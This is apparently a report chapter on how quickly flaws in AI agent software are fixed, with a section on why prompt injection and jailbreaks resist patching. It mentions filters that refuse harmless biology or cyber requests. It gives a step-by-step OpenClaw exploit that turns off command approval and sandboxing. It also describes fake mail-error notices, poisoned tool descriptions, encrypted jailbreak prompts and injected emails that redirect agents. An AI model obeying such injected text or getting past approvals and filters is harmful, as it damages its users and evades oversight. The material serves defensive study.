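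Qualys's much faster times for laptops than for servers also suggest that automation speeds up patching, although the comparison exaggerates the effect because laptops are easier to update anyway. A browser can restart in seconds and reopen its tabs, whereas restarting a company's main database stops other work, and an update may break programs that depend on it. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA & Comply with CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) claims that most high-risk cases are on less critical devices that suit automated patching. If that is right, automation could clear most of the cases and leave staff free to work on the servers. It would not necessarily remove most of the danger, because a single exposed server can pose a greater risk than many laptops.

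Automatic updates also give the maker, or anyone who breaks into the maker's systems, a way to change every customer's machine. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program from SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Staged releases do little against such attacks, because the malicious code can stay inactive while the maker watches for crashes.

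A self-hosted agent on a personal computer could update much as a browser does, since restarting it while it is idle disrupts little. An update might still break the user's add-ons or change how the agent handles a task, and a crash monitor would not detect a change in how it handles tasks. The provider of a hosted agent can try a fix on a small share of sessions and reverse it without any action from users, so it has less reason to delay an update.

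## The patching record of agent software

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly people install fixes for agent software across many products. But several cases are well documented, and patching failed at a different stage in each.

### OpenClaw: many old copies of a new program

A user controls OpenClaw through a page in the browser. That page connects to the gateway, the part of the program that carries out the agent's actions, and identifies itself with a secret token. The security company depthfirst found that a malicious website could steal the token and take over the user's computer. The flaw, CVE-2026-25253, worked as follows, according to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026):

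1. The victim visits the attacker's website. It opens the OpenClaw control page in a background window, using a link that names the attacker's server as the gateway.
2. The control page accepts the new gateway without asking, connects to it and sends the token.
3. A script on the attacker's website uses the victim's browser to connect to the real gateway on the victim's machine. The gateway does not check which website the connection comes from.
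4. With the stolen token, the script turns off the setting that asks the user to approve dangerous commands. It also makes commands run directly on the machine, outside any isolated environment.
5. The script runs whatever command the attacker has chosen.

All this takes milliseconds and doesn't involve the AI model, so the maintainers could repair the flaw like any other bug, by making the control page require the user's confirmation before it connects to a new gateway. They released the fix on 29 January 2026, and depthfirst published the details on 1 February. depthfirst writes that the maintainers acted quickly but doesn't say when it reported the flaw, so it is unclear how long the repair took. Users whose token might already have been stolen also had to replace it.

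The change did not cover every way of redirecting OpenClaw to another gateway. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026), an advisory dated 17 February, describes a related flaw in which one of the agent's tools could supply the gateway's address.

It is hard to tell how many copies stayed vulnerable, partly because the program was spreading so fast. CyberInsider reports that the number of copies rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in the last week of January alone. Two security companies then published scans of the internet:

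| Scanner | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt.io, 3 February | Control pages, recognised by their titles | Over 17,500 |
| SecurityScorecard, after the fix | Copies, recognised by their browser icon | 40,214, at 28,663 internet addresses |

In *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), Hunt.io says that all 17,500 copies it found are vulnerable, but it identified them by page title, which does not show whether a copy has the fix. It also describes the flaw as a missing login check on a page for exporting keys, which doesn't match depthfirst's description. The figure is better read as a count of control pages that anyone on the internet could reach.

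The page titles suggest how old the software was. About 69% of the pages were titled "Clawdbot Control", 22% "Moltbot Control" and 9% "OpenClaw Control". According to depthfirst, Clawdbot and Moltbot are earlier names for OpenClaw, though Hunt.io treats the three as separate programs. If the titles changed with the name, about nine in ten copies were running a release from before the latest renaming. Most of them were at most about two weeks old, if CyberInsider's growth figures are right. A program that changes this quickly can be out of date within days of being installed.

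Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that 12,812 of the copies SecurityScorecard found would let an attacker run code on the machine, and that most copies were older than the fixed version. Since the 12,812 are only 32% of the copies, these statements can both be true only if that count used a stricter test than having an old version. Neither scan gives an update rate, which would require recording the versions of the same copies repeatedly.

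Internet scans are also a poor way to count the potential victims of this attack. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) notes that the attack works even on a copy that accepts connections only from its own machine, because the victim's browser makes the connection. Most people run OpenClaw that way, according to depthfirst, and scanners cannot see those copies. Almost all the addresses that Hunt.io examined more closely belonged to cloud and hosting companies, so the scans provide very little information about people who run the agent on a laptop.

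The known damage is small. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* mentions no confirmed widespread exploitation. The case is good evidence that many people ran old versions, but not that they were harmed as a result.

### Langflow: the fix that did not work

In Langflow, users build an agent by drawing its steps as a diagram, called a flow. A flow's owner can make it public so anyone can run it without logging in. CVE-2026-33017 was a serious flaw in how the server ran public flows. A visitor could send a replacement flow containing Python code, and the server would run the code.

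In 2025, attackers could reach the same code-running function in Langflow through a different address, and the maintainers fixed that flaw by requiring a login. Aviral Srivastava, who found the new flaw, explains in The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* that requiring a login this time would have broken public flows. Srivastava's remedy was to stop accepting replacement flows from visitors.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
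|---|---|
| 26 February | Srivastava reports the flaw |
| 17 March, 20:05 UTC | The maintainers publish an advisory |
| 18 March, 16:04 UTC | First recorded attempt to exploit it |
| 18 March, 20:55 UTC | An attacker begins extracting secrets from a decoy server |
| 25 March | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog |
| 26 March | JFrog reports that the supposedly fixed version is still vulnerable |
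| 8 April | Deadline for federal agencies to apply the fix |
| 13 April | Langflow announces version 1.9 |

The attack times come from *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) by Sysdig, a cloud security company that set up decoy Langflow servers within hours of the advisory. It recorded the first attempt after 20 hours and the first theft of data just before hour 25. Nobody had published an exploit before the first attempt, but the advisory gave attackers enough information by naming the vulnerable address and explaining how code got in.

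Sysdig saw only six internet addresses attack its decoys in the first 48 hours, and four of them sent identical requests, probably for a single operator. In SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours*, the company says it is confident that these attackers were criminals rather than researchers, because they tried to install further malicious software. The secrets they took were bait, but on a real Langflow server they would typically include database passwords and keys to AI and cloud services.

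For weeks, sources disagreed about which version of Langflow fixed CVE-2026-33017. The release notes for version 1.8.2 listed a fix, and both the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's advisory database treated that version as safe. The maintainers' advisory named 1.9.0, which did not yet exist as a regular release. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), writing for the security company JFrog in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, ran a public exploit against 1.8.2, and it worked on both forms in which Langflow is distributed. The maintainers then confirmed that 1.9.0 was the first fixed version. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026) now lists every earlier release as affected, including 1.8.3 and 1.8.4, which came out after the supposed fix.

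People who installed 1.8.2 promptly were therefore still open to attack, though they had good reason to think they were safe. An organisation that tracked patching by version number would have counted those servers as fixed.

Attackers exploited the flaw 20 hours after the advisory, but Langflow (2026) took 27 days to announce a release that fixed it. The package may have appeared slightly before the announcement, but the gap is far too large to blame on users. A development version contained a fix from the start, and Engelberg and Ouzan advised people to switch to it after a recent build blocked the exploit, though many organisations would hesitate to run a development version on an important server. Whether the flaw counts as a zero-day depends on whether an unfinished version counts as a public fix.

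Conflicting records probably lengthened the delay. The federal deadline passed five days before Langflow's announcement. As late as 17 May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) still listed no available solution.

Version 1.9.0 did not end the problem either. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-243* (2026), a record from June, describes visitors sending Python code through the same address in every version up to 1.9.1. Either the first repair missed a route or a later change reopened one. Version 1.9.2 fixed this, but IBM (2026) then disclosed that strangers with a valid job number could use the same group of addresses to cancel other people's jobs or read data from them. Version 1.10.0 fixed that flaw.

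Other parts of Langflow have had similar trouble. IBM's *Security Bulletin* attributes one login flaw to an incomplete earlier fix. According to Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-33309*, attackers could bypass a patch for file uploads because the maintainers had added a check at the entry point but left the underlying storage code unprotected. AI agents often produced similarly narrow repairs in PatchBench. As a result of the maintainers' incomplete fixes, a careful Langflow user had to install at least three security updates between April and June to keep up with flaws in one feature.

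### Sandboxes: old parts in new products

Many agents that write programs run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent's code away from the rest of the machine. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined how fixes reach users of five sandbox products. Each product contains an engine that isolates the code, and a different group of developers often maintains that engine. A fix to the engine doesn't protect the product's users until the product's maker adopts the new version.

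The makers of three engines released nearly all their fixes on the same day as the advisory. They hold back the advisory until the fix is ready, so the same-day releases don't show that they work fast. The products varied much more. The table shows the position in late May 2026.

| Product | Age of its chosen engine version | Serious engine flaws with an unused fix |
|---|---|---|
| arrakis | 471 days | Two, with fixes available for 90 and 7 days |
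| e2b, self-hosted | 399 days | At least one, with a fix available for 44 days |
| e2b, hosted | Not public | Not public |
| microsandbox, gVisor, daytona | Current | None reported |

The danger is smaller than the ages of 471 and 399 days suggest, since an old engine is a security problem only once somebody finds a flaw in it. The exposure windows for known flaws were 90 days at most, but users could do little to shorten them. Someone who installed arrakis in late May would have received an engine with two publicly known flaws, one that could leak data from the host machine and one that might let code escape the sandbox.

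A strong design did not guarantee prompt patching. arrakis runs code in a virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, which is usually much harder to escape than daytona's containers, which share the host's kernel. Yet daytona's standard installation included all the recent engine fixes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov had at first concluded otherwise because they assumed that users would install the engine from Ubuntu's software archive, where Ubuntu had declined to fix three of the flaws. People running the same agent product can therefore have different vulnerabilities, depending on which installation instructions they followed.

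### Email agents: acknowledged but not fixed

The flaws described so far were in ordinary code, and most were eventually fixed. Developers have been slower to act on attacks that manipulate the model's behavior through its input.

In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that read and manage email. The attacker, who needs only the victim's address, sends a message that imitates an error notice from the mail system, such as a warning that storage is full, and describes a plausible fix. The agent treats the notice as real and carries out the fix, which may involve forwarding private messages or deleting mail. This worked in 353 of 480 controlled trials (74%), compared with 5–8% for messages that simply ordered the agent to do something harmful.

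The researchers then tried the attack on 63 real applications, using invented private messages and their own accounts. They got into every application, after about two attempts on average.

The researchers reported the problem to 67 vendors, four that made agent frameworks and 63 that made applications. All four framework makers acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the application makers did. The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers. When the study came out, those flaws were still unfixed, and the researchers withheld the identifiers so that attackers could not look them up. Some of the other reports were still under review, so the final outcome may be better.

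The difficulty of changing how models behave does not fully explain the delay, because Wu and colleagues also built a defence in ordinary software. Before the agent acts on a claim about the mailbox, the program checks the claim with the mail provider. It then checks that the action and its recipient make sense for the user's task. None of the 480 attacks succeeded against this defence. Rewording the agent's instructions left attack success rates at 61% or more.

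The defence covers only one type of deception, and an attacker who knew about it would look for claims that the mail provider cannot check. Application makers could still build it without waiting for a better model.

### Poisoned tools: five reports, five rejections

Some makers do not accept that they have anything to fix. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) studied attacks through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The framework copies each tool's written description into the text that the model reads. An attacker can publish a tool whose description contains hidden instructions, such as to send a private file to the attacker's server.

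Shaikh and Montaruli tested 45 forms of this attack on 18 models in 12 set-ups, a total of 9,720 combinations. Eleven of the set-ups used an agent framework, and the twelfth used OpenAI's interface without one. The attack succeeded in 22.9% of the combinations that gave a usable result. In most of these successes, the agent made the attacker's call but the researchers did not confirm that any data left the machine, partly because many of the fake tools had no working connection. They confirmed the theft of a secret in 12% of the successes.

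The choice of model made far more difference than the choice of framework. Across models, attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the 12 framework set-ups fell between 23% and 26%. None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for hidden instructions. AG2's rate was only 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call, a behaviour its developers had not intended as a defence. For now, a user worried about poisoned tools would gain much more by changing the model than by updating the framework.

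Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about such weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all of them.

| Product | Reason for the rejection | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's software kit | Applications should review the agent's tool calls | The application's developer |
| LangChain (two reports) | The library is supposed to pass on tool information unchanged | Another layer, such as the model |
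| Microsoft's AutoGen | The documentation treats tool servers as trusted | Whoever connects the server |
| deepset's Haystack | Users should vet outside servers, as they would any other service | The user |

Each of these positions has some merit. The protocol carries the text, the framework passes it on, the model follows it and the user chose the tool, so each maker can point to another layer better placed to stop the attack. A conventional bug like Langflow's is harder to blame on another layer, because one program ran code that it should have blocked.

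LangChain's position also has practical support. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner for tool descriptions, which blocked only 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. A framework that relied on it would still miss most of the attacks, and the false alarms would annoy honest developers.

The argument that users should vet their tools is weaker. A tool's author can change its description after the user has approved it, so a careful check at installation may not be enough. A framework could store a fingerprint of each approved description and warn the user if the description changes, which requires no AI and little computing. This would not catch a tool that was malicious from the start, but it would make the user's vetting more useful. deepset did agree to make its documentation clearer about the risk.

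Rejections like these also distort the patching record. If the maker does not accept that a flaw exists, it usually issues no advisory or fix, and the flaw never enters the statistics on how long fixes take. Makers are inconsistent about this, since similar attacks on email agents did receive CVE identifiers.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act may force some makers to take responsibility. It applies to products with digital elements sold in the EU. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, sets out its main duties:

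- A manufacturer must assess the security risks of its product and take care in choosing components made by others.
- Subject to that assessment, the product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale.
- The manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and supply security updates throughout a stated support period.
- If attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability, the manufacturer must report it, on a schedule of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days.

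The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. A flaw like Langflow's would now trigger a report if the software's maker falls under the law. The OpenClaw flaw probably would not have, because nobody had confirmed real attacks. The email flaws would trigger a report only if attackers began to use them, but from December 2027 the makers of the affected products may have to fix them even without attacks.

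The duty to take care over components should make it harder for a company that sells an email agent to blame the framework inside it. Whether a weakness to prompt injection counts as a vulnerability under the Act is less clear, and Mayoral-Vilches deliberately sets the question aside. The definition covers weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough, but a maker could reply that the product works as documented. Unlike CISA's directive, the Act sets no number of days for a fix. It also puts most of the burden on manufacturers, an approach that some legal scholars consider poorly suited to open-source software, which includes OpenClaw and many agent frameworks.

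Mayoral-Vilches, who works for a company that develops security agents, argues that AI has already made it impossible for manufacturers to outpace attackers by patching "without delay". The cases above suggest a more basic problem for agents, because some of their makers have not yet agreed to patch promptly at all.

### Hosted agents

A hosted agent avoids some of these failures. If every copy of Langflow had run on its maker's servers, the maker could have installed the development fix without waiting for a regular release, and users would not have had to work out which version was safe.

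Hosting does not help when the maker has no fix or does not want to write one. Some of the 63 email applications were probably hosted, but the researchers still got into all of them.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking how fast providers act. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could date the engine in the self-hosted version of e2b to the day, because its code is public. They could not tell which engine customers of the hosted version were using, so it may have been fully patched or just as old. A scanner can often identify the version of a self-hosted agent, but usually only the provider can say when a hosted one was repaired.

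## Why prompt injection and jailbreaks resist patching

Some makers have refused to treat prompt injection as a flaw they should fix. Providers that do try to fix it can usually make the bad behaviour rarer but cannot eliminate it. Most of the evidence on this comes from tests of model behaviour, not from attacks on real users.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Programmers can often remove a code flaw completely because ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a database program can accept a command with a blank in it and, separately, a customer's name to fill the blank. The program will never run the name as a command, whatever the customer types.

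A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one text. The developer can mark where the web page begins and train the model to give that part less authority. But the mark is also just text, and the model's learned tendency to follow it may fail on unfamiliar wording.

The model cannot ignore every instruction it finds in outside content. A user who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the installation steps on the program's website. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user, and attackers write their text to mislead it.

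Some attacks contain no instructions. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes one that the security researcher Johann Rehberger built against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The user asks for a summary of a web page, and the site refuses the agent's first request. The agent sensibly declines to run a suspicious program along the way, but its attempts to get around the error still lead it, step by step, to run the attacker's code. A filter for malicious commands would find none on the page.

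### What the available fixes cost

The quickest but weakest fix is to change the model's instructions, for example by telling it to distrust requests in emails. On a hosted agent, this can take effect with the next request and costs almost nothing. But in the tests on email agents, rewording the instructions left attack success rates at 61% or more.

A provider can also update a filter, often a smaller model that inspects text before the main model acts on it. This takes longer, because someone has to collect examples and check for false alarms, but the main model does not change. The usual drawback is that the filter blocks harmless requests. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions caused Anthropic's system to switch to a weaker model.

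A filter can also miss malicious instructions that the main model can decipher. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an attack on the assistant Grok, in which a researcher at Adversa encrypted the instructions and supplied the key. The encrypted text was meaningless to the filter, but Grok decrypted it and followed the instructions. Grok's developer learned of the flaw in June 2026, but Grok was still leaking data in August.

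Further training changes the model itself. It can teach the model to resist a whole family of attacks, but it takes the most computing power and its effects are hard to limit to those attacks. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

A new model can also lose a protection that an older one had. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's model that, with its biological filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests at the same stage. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and on 6 November received updated versions, which refused every request in that test. That was quick, but OpenAI had not yet released the model, so the fix did not have to reach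 any users. The updated model might also still comply with requests worded differently from those in the test.

### Rapid response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that providers stop seeking a perfect defence and instead block each new kind of jailbreak soon after it appears. Their method has three steps:

1. The provider finds a successful jailbreak in its records.
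2. A language model writes many imitations of it, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers generated 1,000 for each kind of jailbreak.
3. The provider trains its filter on the imitations, mixed with harmless requests.

In tests on three models, a filter that had learned from one example of each of six known kinds of jailbreak reduced success rates by an average of 99.6% for further attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for variants it had not seen. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Text-matching rules written by a model also worked well on the original kinds of attack but did much worse on the variants.

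These results assume that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. The researchers also fixed the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker would study the new filter and adapt to it. Rapid response also does not prevent the first successful attack, and the attacker may need only one.

OpenAI tries to find attacks on the agent in its Atlas web browser before outsiders do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained an AI attacker by rewarding it for successful injections. The attacker drafts an injection, sees in a simulation how the agent would react, and revises the draft. It can also read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see.

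In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trains the agent against the attacks that work, and by December 2025 it had given all Atlas users a model trained this way. It still wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

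OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker that OpenAI trained alongside the models it attacks, so that each side has to keep improving. The training used as much computing power as some of the company's largest runs for refining a model. In a recreation of an earlier public contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. An early version discovered a class of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI reports that this class works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released after several rounds of such training. This suggests that the attack still works occasionally even though it is known. OpenAI also reports that the training did not reduce the model's normal abilities.

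GPT-5.6 Sol resists attacks from the user better than attacks that arrive in outside content, which are the greater danger for most agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports failure rates of 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the failure rate on the indirect attacks fell a further 18-fold, to 0.21%. But on attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two tests differ in several ways, but the contrast suggests that a model learns to resist its trainer's attacks better than other people's.

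### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed that defences that score well in published tests can fail against attackers who adapt to them. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. The earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues instead revised their attacks in response to each defence, using several automated methods and a contest with more than 500 people, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

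Two of the defences change the text the model reads. One marks the trusted parts, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted content to keep the model on task. Old attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task, so reminding the model of the task does not help against it.

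The study's results are good evidence that a low score on a fixed test means little, but they do not show that anyone can break a commercial agent nine times out of ten. Many of the defences were research prototypes that the team tested one at a time, whereas providers combine several. The team also assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much they needed.

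The Claude Code case repeated the pattern in August 2026. According to Heaton, Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test the agent's automatic approval mode against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Rehberger's attack then succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of trials. If the 720 runs had been a random sample of what attackers would try, zero successes would have put the true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But Rehberger designed an attack for this agent, so the earlier results were weak evidence of whether it would work.

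Attackers can adapt an attack quickly. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that proposes reasons an agent might fail, tests each with an attack and keeps the explanations that hold up. They ran it against Claude Code and Codex, using models from three Chinese companies for both agents. After at most 100 trial attacks in each set-up, the system succeeded in 47.0% of new cases, with one attempt at each.

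Mao and colleagues also tried to repair the weaknesses they had found. By removing the conditions that made the attacks possible, they cut the success rate on one set of tests by 41 percentage points. Their attacks had succeeded in about 76% of those tests, so if the two figures share a baseline, they still succeeded in about 35%. On another set, attacks that other researchers had already published worked slightly better than the new ones, so some models evidently remain vulnerable to known attacks.

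### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a success rate of 1%, 100 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Halving the rate to 0.5% leaves a 39% chance, and the attacker can restore the original odds by making about twice as many attempts.

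| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. The next table combines results from OpenAI's system card with figures for Anthropic's models from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and VentureBeat.

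| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |

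The OpenAI and Anthropic figures may come from different versions of Gray Swan's test, so they are not a reliable way to rank the companies. The attacks on GPT-6 Astra came from contests held by April 2026, months before its release in September. Nobody had adapted them to the new model, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

The formula also needs care, because real attempts are seldom independent. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* show how large the error can be:

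| Attempts | Predicted from the first attempt | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The most likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. As an extreme example, suppose attacks succeed a fifth of the time on one task in 20 and never on the rest. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has succeeded on only 5% of tasks, rather than the 63% expected if every task had a 1% success rate.

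The formula can also underestimate the danger. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt. Many users also run the same model, so an attacker who finds an attack that works on one user can often use it against many others at once.

Providers can limit jailbreak attempts by closing accounts that repeatedly make them. Prompt injection is harder to limit this way because the attacker needs no account. The attacker can put the malicious text on a website or send it to thousands of people, and each agent that reads it gives them another attempt.

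### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no defence can bring the success rate of attacks to exactly zero. The paper adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A journal published the argument in May 2026, and NIST presented it as a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

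The argument rests on these assumptions:

- A policy divides all possible prompts into acceptable ones and unacceptable ones, which the system blocks.
- Prompts can be of any length. There are then infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to one makes another.
- The guardrails act as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it.
- The system has unlimited computing power.

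Vassilev uses a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but most texts of that length need a program about as long as the text itself. The proof goes as follows:

1. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs have a length of n or less, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many unacceptable prompts, every program that prints them is longer than n.
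2. Suppose the checker could verify this for some prompt x. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and print x.
3. That search program contains the number n, which takes up only about log₂ n bits, and some instructions of fixed length. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n.
4. A program shorter than n would then print x, which contradicts what the checker verified. So the checker can never verify such a statement.

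This is a sound argument about what the checker can prove, as long as the checker never accepts a false statement. But it does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker cannot prove is about how long a program must be to print x, not about whether x is harmful. A filter can block x without determining that length. In fact, the proof takes x from the prompts that the policy already blocks.

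A simple counterexample is a filter that blocks every prompt. Vassilev's theorem applies to it as much as to any other filter, but no attack gets through. Such a filter is useless, and the real difficulty is to block harmful prompts while letting useful ones through, but the theorem doesn't take usefulness into account. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a related impossibility theorem for gatekeepers of AI agents. A gatekeeper that fails to certify some safe programs might still stop every dangerous one, so this limit concerns usefulness more directly than security.

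Vassilev's second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can print every blocked prompt. The statement about program length is then false, so failing to verify it is not a weakness. The length limit also means that a complete list of harmful prompts exists in principle. Vassilev notes that there are far too many possible prompts for anyone to test, but this is a practical obstacle rather than a logical one.

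Defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks have repeatedly failed when skilled people attacked them, which is reason to expect that some attack will always exist. People can express the same request in endless ways, and its meaning often depends on context. Vassilev gives the example of a question about how people break the encryption that banks use, which could come from a historian, a student or a thief. A perfect filter for a useful general-purpose agent is therefore very unlikely, though this evidence does not prove one impossible.

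Even if a successful attack always exists, it may be hard to find. Any password can eventually be guessed, but a good one is safe because guessing it would take too long. Models give less protection than passwords because attackers can learn from a model's answers which approaches are promising, while a wrong password guess reveals almost nothing. Vassilev accepts the distinction between whether an attack exists and how hard it is to find. The proof doesn't show attackers how to find one, and Vassilev advises defenders to keep searching for attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to recover from successful ones. According to NIST, the goal is for new exploits to cost more than attackers can spend.

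### Whether rarer attacks are enough

Attack success rates are falling quickly, which is a reason for optimism. Each company's latest model in the table did about three times better on Gray Swan's attacks than the model before it. The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic considers Claude Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken that model, Anthropic investigated and found that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only general public information. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, but it suggests that some public jailbreaks give attackers nothing useful.

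Criminals need an attack to pay, not merely to work. Suppose it costs F to develop an attack and c to make each attempt, that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attack claims N victims before the provider blocks it. The average cost per victim is

F ÷ N + c ÷ p.

As an invented example, let development cost $5,000 and each attempt one cent.

| Success rate | Victims before the provider blocks the attack | Cost per victim |
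|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | $1.50 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | $10.50 |
| 1% | 20 | $251 |

Making the model ten times more resistant raises the attacker's cost per victim to $10.50, but blocking the attack after 20 victims raises it to $251. Rapid response can therefore make a mass attack unprofitable even if the model remains vulnerable to the next attack. It offers much less protection when one victim is worth more than the full cost of developing the attack, as a company's finance agent might be.

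Attacks may also be getting easier to carry out. GPT-Red is not available to outsiders, but its results show that an automated attacker can far outdo human testers, and Mao and colleagues' system needed few trials. Low attack success rates can also reflect weak tests. PromptArmor, a security company, says no attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on any known benchmark except its own *FrontierBreach*, which is based on office tasks.

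The best results also depend on safeguards around the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A developer who builds an agent on the same model without them may see a rate much closer to 31.5%.

The most helpful evidence on whether patching can keep pace would be a measurement of how much a skilled outsider must spend to break a current agent with all its protections on. Nasr and colleagues did not account for cost, and most published tests report success rates for a fixed number of attempts. On present evidence, the best hosted agents may already be poor targets for crimes that depend on large numbers of low-value victims. An agent that controls something valuable still needs a design that limits what it can do after an injection succeeds.

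### Weights that nobody can recall

Patching assumes the provider can change the model people are using. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can release an improved version later but cannot alter or delete the copies people already have.

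For prompt injection, this is the familiar problem of self-hosted software: users want the fix, but each of them has to install it.

Jailbreaks are harder to patch than prompt injection because the attacker is the user, who has no reason to install a fix. Someone who wants a model without restrictions can keep the old weights, discard the developer's instructions and run the model without a filter. They can also train it further until it stops refusing.

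Published weights also make it easier to search for attacks. In what Nasr and colleagues call the "white-box" setting, an attacker can inspect a model's weights and internal workings and calculate how a change to the prompt would affect the output. With a downloaded model, attackers can do this in private and make as many attempts as their computers allow. No provider sees the failed attempts, so none can close the attacker's account or begin a rapid response.

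Stolen weights would have the same effect, which is one reason for developers of hosted models to guard them closely. OpenAI says it encrypts the stored versions of GPT-6 Astra and restricts access to them. If a developer discovers a dangerous behaviour the day after a model's weights become public, it can warn people and offer a safer version, but attackers can keep using the original as long as they have a machine to run it.

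## How fast a compromised agent does harm that cannot be undone

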